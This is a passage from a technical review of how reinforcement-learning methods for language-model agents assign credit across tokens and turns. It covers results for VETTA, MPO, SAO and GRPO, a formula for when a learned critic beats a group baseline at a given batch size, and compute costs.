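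| Token | VETTA | MPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 236 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 250 (the rise) | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

VETTA gives more credit to all the tokens up to the rise, while MPO gives more to the last few dozen before it. MPO is more precise if the critic responds at once, but VETTA works better if the critic responds late.

Chen and colleagues compared VETTA with critics that used only one scale. ScienceWorld is a set of simulated science tasks. In the second version of Sokoban, the agent also received rewards along the way.

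| Task | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO | VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, sparse reward | 35.4% | 78.1% | 84.9% |
| Sokoban, frequent rewards | 29.2% | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| ScienceWorld | 40.6% | 50.7% | 52.2% |

Turn-level credit accounts for most of the improvement on these tasks, but on WebShop, token-level PPO beat Turn-PPO at both model sizes. VETTA also kept only the first two layers of its critic, while the other two methods used all 28 or 36. In a separate test, the two-layer critic gave better results than the full one and took about 90% less computing time, so VETTA's lead does not come only from combining the scales.

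An ablation on WebShop shows that the subtraction matters. With the same two-headed critic, the success rate was 72.8% with VETTA's rule, 67.4% with token advantages alone, 59.8% with turn advantages alone and 55.0% with a plain sum of the two. But turn advantages alone reached 68.0% when the critic had only the turn head to train. Which scale works better therefore depends on how the critic is trained, even on a single task.

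Ren and colleagues tested MPO mainly on search tasks. GAIA is a test for general assistants, and HLE consists of expert-level exam questions. These are the scores for a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 40.9% | 31.7% | 7.2% |
| SAO | 43.8% | 35.6% | 8.2% |
| MPO with turn credit only | 41.8% | 34.2% | 7.9% |
| MPO with token-level probability ratios | 45.7% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
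| Full MPO | 48.1% | 39.5% | 9.9% |

Turn credit alone was slightly better than PPO but worse than SAO's token-level credit on all three tests. Adding the differences within turns raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus by 6.3 points. Full MPO also weights each token's update by how much the probability of its whole turn has changed, and removing this weighting lowered the score by 2.4 points. Each setting had one training run, and the reported scores are from the best checkpoint.

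How far credit reached across turns seemed to matter less. Reducing the turn-level λ from 0.8 to 0.6 lowered the BrowseComp-Plus score by only 0.6 points, although raising it to 0.85 lowered the score by 1.7. The runs in the analysis of value predictions averaged only about eight turns, so these results are weak evidence about runs with a hundred.

Ren and colleagues justify the separate scales by observing that, in a typical run, 89.5% of the variation in their critic's predictions was between turns rather than within them. This may mean that most progress happens between turns, for instance when a search returns useful information. But a critic that flattened its predictions within turns would produce the same pattern even if important changes happened there. Only restarting runs from points within turns could distinguish these explanations.

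### Why SAO did better with token-level values

Hou and colleagues tried turn-level values too, and found them worse. Their experiment used competition mathematics with a Python tool and compared three versions of SAO after 400 training steps:

| Value used | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| One per token | 89.8% | 66.8% |
| Prediction at the last token of each turn | 87.3% | 62.8% |
| Average prediction over each turn | 85.8% | 60.5% |

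They conclude that token-level training gives the critic and policy more detailed information about the logic of an answer. How far back credit reaches is unlikely to explain the difference, because they adapted λ to the number of turns. With 30 turns, the first turn would get a weight of 0.52, the same as under their token-level rule.

A more important difference is that Turn-PPO takes the value from the prediction before a response, while both turn-level versions of SAO use predictions from the response itself. Suppose a response raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8. With an accurate critic, Turn-PPO gives it an average advantage of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the value comes from the end of the response, it is already 0.8, so at λ = 1 the advantage is +0.2 in the 80% of attempts that succeed and −0.8 in the rest, which averages to zero.

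This baseline violates the condition derived earlier because it depends on the tokens being evaluated. An accurate critic would remove nearly all the useful signal at any λ. The model still improved, which suggests its critic's estimates left out much of each response's progress.

This explanation is an inference, and it can't be complete, because averaging over the turn did worse than using the last token. The average includes predictions from before the improvement, so it should have preserved more of the signal. The comparison still doesn't rule out Turn-PPO's design, which Hou and colleagues did not test.

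The tasks also differ. A turn in WebShop or Sokoban usually ends in one short action, so a single advantage may describe it well. A turn in competition mathematics can contain a long argument with several decisions, which only token-level credit can separate. SAO also used a 30-billion-parameter model and a critic with extensive pretraining, whereas the Turn-PPO and VETTA experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters. A stronger critic may be better at judging individual tokens. Token-level values outperformed the better turn-level version by less than one problem out of 30 on AIME 2025, but by 4 points on BeyondAIME.

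### Where the comparison with brains fails

The dopamine studies concern the discount factor γ, which changes what a neuron predicts. MPO instead uses a different λ at each of its two scales, which only changes how TD errors are divided among turns and tokens. Its critic predicts the same undiscounted chance of success at both scales. This comparison and the ones that follow are inferences.

Turn-PPO discounts by only 1% per turn and at a single rate. VETTA comes closest to the dopamine system because its two heads have different discount factors. But the order is reversed, because the head that evaluates single tokens doesn't discount at all, whereas in rats the region that handles brief movements has the shortest horizon.

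The units also differ, as they did for eligibility traces. Dopamine neurons discount over seconds, while the training methods use tokens and turns, whose boundaries come from the transcript's format. A turn may be a one-line command or thousands of tokens of reasoning.

None of the three methods uses several discount rates to estimate when a reward will arrive, although VETTA already makes the necessary predictions. Suppose an agent gets a single reward at the end, and that before some turn, the token head predicts 0.5 and the turn head predicts 0.3. Their ratio is 0.6, or about 0.95¹⁰, which suggests that success, if it comes, is roughly ten turns away. An agent close to its turn limit could use this estimate to decide whether to finish its current plan or try a shorter one.

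## When a critic is worth its cost

VETTA, MPO and SAO need a critic, and GRPO does not. A good critic lowers the noise, but its mistakes add bias when λ is below 1. GRPO's group baseline avoids that bias but leaves more noise. More attempts average out the noise but can't remove the bias.

In November 2026, Wei and colleagues expressed this trade-off as a formula and tested how it changes with batch size, the number of attempts per update.

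### Alignment and noise scale

The usual measure of such errors is mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus V/B, where V is the variance of a single attempt's gradient estimate and B is the batch size. Wei and colleagues measure the update's direction instead, because popular optimizers such as AdamW largely ignore the gradient's overall size. The two measures can disagree. For example, with groups of G attempts, Dr. GRPO's average update is (1 − 1/G) times the true gradient, so its shorter length adds bias to the squared error even though it points in exactly the right direction.

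Two numbers then describe an estimator. Its alignment c is the cosine of the angle between its average update and the true policy gradient. This is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Its noise scale ν is V divided by the squared length of the average update. With a noise scale of 100, a batch of 100 attempts contains as much noise as signal.

The expected cosine between one batch's update and the true gradient is approximately

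c / √(1 + ν/B).

To derive this, let μ be the average update. A batch update's component along the true gradient averages c‖μ‖, because the noise averages to zero. Its squared length averages ‖μ‖² + V/B, or ‖μ‖²(1 + ν/B), because noise adds length in every direction. Dividing the average component by the square root of the average squared length gives the formula, which is approximate because it uses a typical length in place of each batch's actual length.

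When B is much smaller than ν, the cosine is about c√(B/ν), so quadrupling the batch doubles the cosine. When B is much larger than ν, the cosine is close to c, and adding more attempts to the batch barely changes it.

Suppose a group baseline has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 1,000. One critic bootstraps heavily, which lowers its noise scale to 100 but also lowers its alignment to 0.8. Another bootstraps lightly and has a noise scale of 300 and an alignment of 0.95. The formula gives these expected cosines:

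| Batch size | Heavy bootstrapping | Light bootstrapping | Group baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 128 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 16,384 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

At a batch size of 16, the heavily bootstrapped critic is more than twice as good as the group baseline. At 16,384 it is clearly worse. Setting the two formulas equal gives the batch size at which they cross:

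B* = (c_critic² × ν_group − c_group² × ν_critic) / (c_group² − c_critic²).

For heavy bootstrapping, this is (640 − 100)/0.36 = 1,500. For light bootstrapping, it is about 6,200, and beyond that point the group baseline's lead is so small that it might not be noticeable in training.

### Why longer attempts are noisier

As explained earlier, the variance of the simplest estimator is at most C × H for an attempt of H actions with a total reward between 0 and 1. Dividing by the squared length of the true gradient g gives a bound on the noise scale:

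ν ≤ CH/‖g‖² − 1.

If the true gradient stays the same size as attempts get longer, this bound grows in proportion to H. Without the limit on total reward, an agent could earn a point for every action, so the squared reward could reach H² and the variance bound would grow as H³.

A simple example shows that the noise really grows, which a bound alone doesn't show. Suppose an attempt consists of H coin flips, each with its own adjustable weight, and succeeds if the first flip is heads. The coins start out fair, so ∇ log π is +½ for heads and −½ for tails. With a baseline of ½, the advantage is +½ after a success and −½ after a failure. For the first flip, ∇ log π and the advantage always have the same sign, so their product is +¼. For every other flip, the product is +¼ or −¼ at random.

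The signal therefore has a squared length of 1/16, and each of the H − 1 irrelevant flips adds 1/16 to the variance, so the noise scale ν is H − 1. Increasing the number of flips from 100 to 10,000 raises ν from 99 to 9,999, although the agent has nothing more to learn.

An accurate critic removes all of this noise, even at λ = 1. After the first flip it predicts 1 or 0, which equals the final reward, so every later flip gets an advantage of 0. A critic that always predicts ½ is no better than the group baseline. Longer attempts contain more noise for a critic to remove, but it can do so only if its predictions change at the decisive steps.

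### What the experiments compared

Wei and colleagues carried out more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

| | Control tasks | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small network | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Longest attempt | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 64 turns |
| Batch sizes | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
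| Training seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The control tasks were Pendulum, in which the policy swings up a pole and balances it, and HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with six joints. Both normally give a reward at every step, but the researchers gave the total reward only at the end. The terminal agents typed commands to complete a task, and hidden tests determined the reward.

PPO and GRPO used the same rule for turning advantages into weight changes and the same number of attempts per batch, but GRPO usually made 16 attempts per task and PPO made one. The critics learned from final rewards and received information hidden from the policy. The policy's λ adapted to length, with an α of 0.1 for heavy bootstrapping and 0.5 or 1.5 for lighter bootstrapping. The researchers counted one method as ahead only if the gap was more than twice its standard error.

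### Gradient measurements in the control tasks

In the control tasks, about two million attempts from a frozen policy gave a precise estimate of the true gradient. Wei and colleagues measured c and ν at the largest batch size, then used the formula to predict the cosine at six smaller sizes. The median prediction error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum.

In HalfCheetah, PPO's updates always had lower alignment than GRPO's, and the gap widened during training when bootstrapping was heavy. PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the critic improved neither alignment nor noise, so the formula favours GRPO's group baseline at every batch size.

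In HalfCheetah, GRPO's noise scale rose with the number of actions, from 144 with 5 actions to 1,949 with 25 and 4,032 with 200. The variance of the simplest estimator stayed at about 2% of the C × H bound at all three lengths. It therefore grew almost in proportion to the number of actions, while the squared length of the true gradient only doubled. In Pendulum, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 447 and then 533, but these policies came from runs with different batch sizes, so the comparison is less reliable.

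The training results agree with the measurements. In Pendulum, GRPO outperformed heavily bootstrapped PPO at batch sizes of 4 and up with 5 actions, 256 and up with 25 actions, and only at 65,536 with 200 actions. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, lightly bootstrapped PPO still outperformed GRPO at a batch size of 65,536.

PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size. So in these tasks, a critic used only as a baseline was about as useful as one also used for light bootstrapping.

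### Results with language models

The terminal agents showed the same pattern. This table gives average scores on two tests of command-line work, on which the starting model scored 18.0%:

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and all three methods tied at 2,048.

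In mathematics, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 at 16. From 1,024 upward, GRPO tied with lightly bootstrapped PPO. Heavily bootstrapped PPO fell behind, scoring 46.3% against GRPO's 48.3% at 1,024 and 46.9% against 48.1% at 4,096. The larger batch did not close the gap, as one would expect if the remaining error were bias.

The evidence for agents is weaker than it looks in the table. Each score comes from a single training run, and the standard errors reflect only repeated testing of the finished model, so another run might change the order. The agent and mathematics experiments also differed in model, domain and training method, so the later tie for agents can't be attributed to length alone. Wei and colleagues tested the formula's predictions only in the control tasks. They trained the language models with AdamW, which rescales each weight's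 update separately, so the cosine with the true gradient is a less direct guide to progress for those models.

Wei and colleagues point out that two earlier papers, SAO and VAPO, used batches of 128 and 512 attempts, both in the range where critics helped Wei's terminal agents. Part of the advantage they report for critics may therefore depend on batch size.

A better critic could also change when a critic is worth using. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 mathematics problems and gave every method the same number of attempts. Their critic-based method did better than both Dr. GRPO with 16 attempts per problem and an ordinary critic that already had Monte Carlo targets and a length-adaptive λ.

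Those critics differed in only two ways. Qi and colleagues kept predictions within the range of possible rewards and stopped rescaling each batch's advantages to a standard deviation of 1. Real advantages shrink as a policy approaches its best performance, and the updates should shrink with them, but rescaling enlarges the remaining noise to the size of a strong signal. Wei and colleagues rescaled advantages in their PPO runs. Without rescaling, PPO might have stayed ahead at larger batch sizes, but no experiment described here tests that.

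### What a critic costs in computing time

A critic takes time to train, but it can reduce the number of attempts a batch needs. In the example above, reaching a cosine of 0.6 takes about 130 attempts with the heavily bootstrapped critic and 560 with the group baseline, so the critic would be worth using even if it made each attempt take four times as long. Reaching 0.78 takes about 1,900 attempts with the critic and 1,550 with the group baseline, so the critic isn't worth using for that target even if it adds no time per attempt.

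Wei and colleagues found a similar reversal in the terminal agents. PPO with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with a batch size of 512 while using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computing time.

The estimate of 91 hours excludes about 50 hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. A team that trained only one agent would need about 141 hours in total, still less than half of GRPO's 342. The estimates also exclude the processor time used to run the agents' commands. That time grows with the number of attempts, so including it would favour PPO in this comparison.

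However, all the terminal-reward runs had 200 updates. GRPO with a batch size of 128 could have made about four times as many updates with the compute used for the 512 run, and might have caught up. The comparison shows which method learned more from a fixed number of updates, but not which would need the least compute if each used its best schedule.

A critic has another possible benefit, because it allows a batch to cover more tasks. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) proves this for a fixed baseline. Let u be the variance of the average gradient between tasks and w the variance between attempts at the same task. With m attempts at each of B/m tasks, the variance of the batch gradient is

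(m × u + w) / B.

For a given B, the variance is smallest when m is 1. If w is nine times u, making eight attempts per task raises the variance by 70%. In the paper's measurements, eight attempts per prompt were also noisier than one, especially with prompts from several domains. But the effect can be small. In HalfCheetah, Wei and colleagues found that PPO's expected cosine changed by less than 0.01 between one and 16 attempts per starting position.

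### Mixing the two baselines

Venkatraman and colleagues avoid having to choose in advance. Their method, TETHER, uses a weighted average of both baselines:

bₜ = (1 − ρ) × (average reward of the other attempts) + ρ × V̂(sₜ).

At ρ = 0 this is the leave-one-out group baseline, and at ρ = 1 it is an ordinary critic. Training starts at ρ = 0, when the critic has learned little. After each batch, the program finds the ρ that would have predicted that batch's rewards with the smallest squared error. It moves ρ 5% of the way toward that value and uses the result only for the next batch, so that no attempt's own reward enters its baseline.

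A mixture can be better than either of its parts. Suppose the group average has a mean squared error of 0.08 as an estimate of the true value, the critic has 0.04, and their errors are uncorrelated. The error of the mixture is

(1 − ρ)² × 0.08 + ρ² × 0.04,

which is smallest at ρ = 0.08/(0.08 + 0.04), or two thirds. The error there is about 0.027, a third lower than the critic's. If both baselines tend to be wrong in the same places, the gain is smaller.

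Venkatraman and colleagues compared TETHER with a plain critic and a plain group average on four tasks, using 4-billion-parameter models and two or three runs per method. TETHER earned higher rewards than the plain critic on all four. It beat the group average on a mixture of reasoning puzzles and on proving theorems in Lean, matched it on predicting program behaviour, and did worse on Sudoku.

ρ also rose highest on Sudoku, so by the end the critic predicted rewards well. The researchers suspect that the plain critic harmed the policy earlier, when the critic was still inaccurate, and that the policy never recovered. Starting from the group average limited this harm.

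*EVPO* (2026) switches between the two baselines instead of mixing them. It uses the critic when the critic's explained variance is positive in the current batch, and an average of rewards otherwise. Venkatraman and colleagues think switching may suit small batches or a critic that changes quickly, because it needs no gradual fitting. But it can't benefit when the two baselines make different mistakes.

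Both methods need the full computing resources of a critic, and TETHER also needs several attempts per task. In Venkatraman and colleagues' experiments, the critic used two eight-GPU machines in addition to the two to four that the group average used. They matched the number of attempts but not the total computing power, so the results don't show whether the extra GPUs would have been more useful for generating more attempts.

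### The case for leaving the critic out

A group baseline has no weights to train and makes no predictions that could be wrong. Hou and colleagues, who favour critics, acknowledge that a full-sized one roughly doubles the memory needed for training. Smaller critics need less memory. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* avoids a second large network by estimating value with a small probe on the policy's internal activity.

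Critics also need more tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares PPO and GRPO on mathematics with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 and came close to it at λ = 1. The paper concludes that GRPO is more practical, since PPO needed a critic and a search for the right λ to get similar results.

*DeepSeek-R1* also argues that values are hard to predict in long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. This makes value harder to learn from an unfinished text, and the audits in mathematics suggest that the worry was justified. Value is still meaningful, though, because a correct value averages over all the revisions the model might make. A third argument in the report is that PPO discourages long answers by applying a penalty at every token for drifting from the original model. That argument applies to one version of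 PPO, not to critics in general.

Training without a critic also works at large scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, each trained with GRPO, and a final model that learns to imitate them all. This shows that strong agents don't require a critic, but not that a critic would have made them worse. A developer that can use very large batches also has the least to gain from a critic, according to Wei and colleagues' results.

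### When attempts are scarce

Large batches cost more when each attempt is long. Generating attempts took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in Wei and colleagues' terminal runs, and agents may also need paid tools or another model to judge their work. The savings they report at a batch size of 2,048 imply that the critic added roughly 20% to 40% to the cost of a run. If the critic reduces the number of attempts needed by a third, using it costs no more overall.

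Sometimes a model gets only one attempt at a task. A user who asks an assistant for a report, for example, will judge only one report. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task in which the preferred style changed twice during training, from cute to theatrical to classical. Another model judged each text and gave a reward of 1 only if the text was good and in the current style. GRPO can't form a group from one attempt, so they compared SAO's critic with a running average of the last 128 rewards.

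SAO recovered faster after each change and reached higher rewards. A running average adjusts slowly when conditions change. If it is still 0.9 when the preference shifts, a success in the new style counts as only +0.1 and a failure in the old one as −0.9. The updates stay noisier until the average adjusts. The test used short texts and artificial preferences, so it provides little evidence about long agent runs.

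An agent that gets only one attempt per user can still make more attempts in training. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* that a single attempt may never reveal a better way to do the task, however accurately a critic judges it. Their agent saves a copy of its workspace before starting. When the machine is idle, the agent retries the task in separate copies, scores these attempts itself using the user's one piece of feedback as a guide, and learns from them with group baselines.

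On simulated office and research tasks, this approach improved two small models more than the other methods tested. The standard reinforcement-learning method in the comparison, REINFORCE++, has no critic, so the result doesn't show that extra attempts are better than a well-trained critic. The approach also replaces one source of bias with another, since the agent's scores for its own work can be wrong in ways that more attempts won't correct. And the agent must be able to repeat the task in private, which is possible for a spreadsheet but not for an email already delivered.
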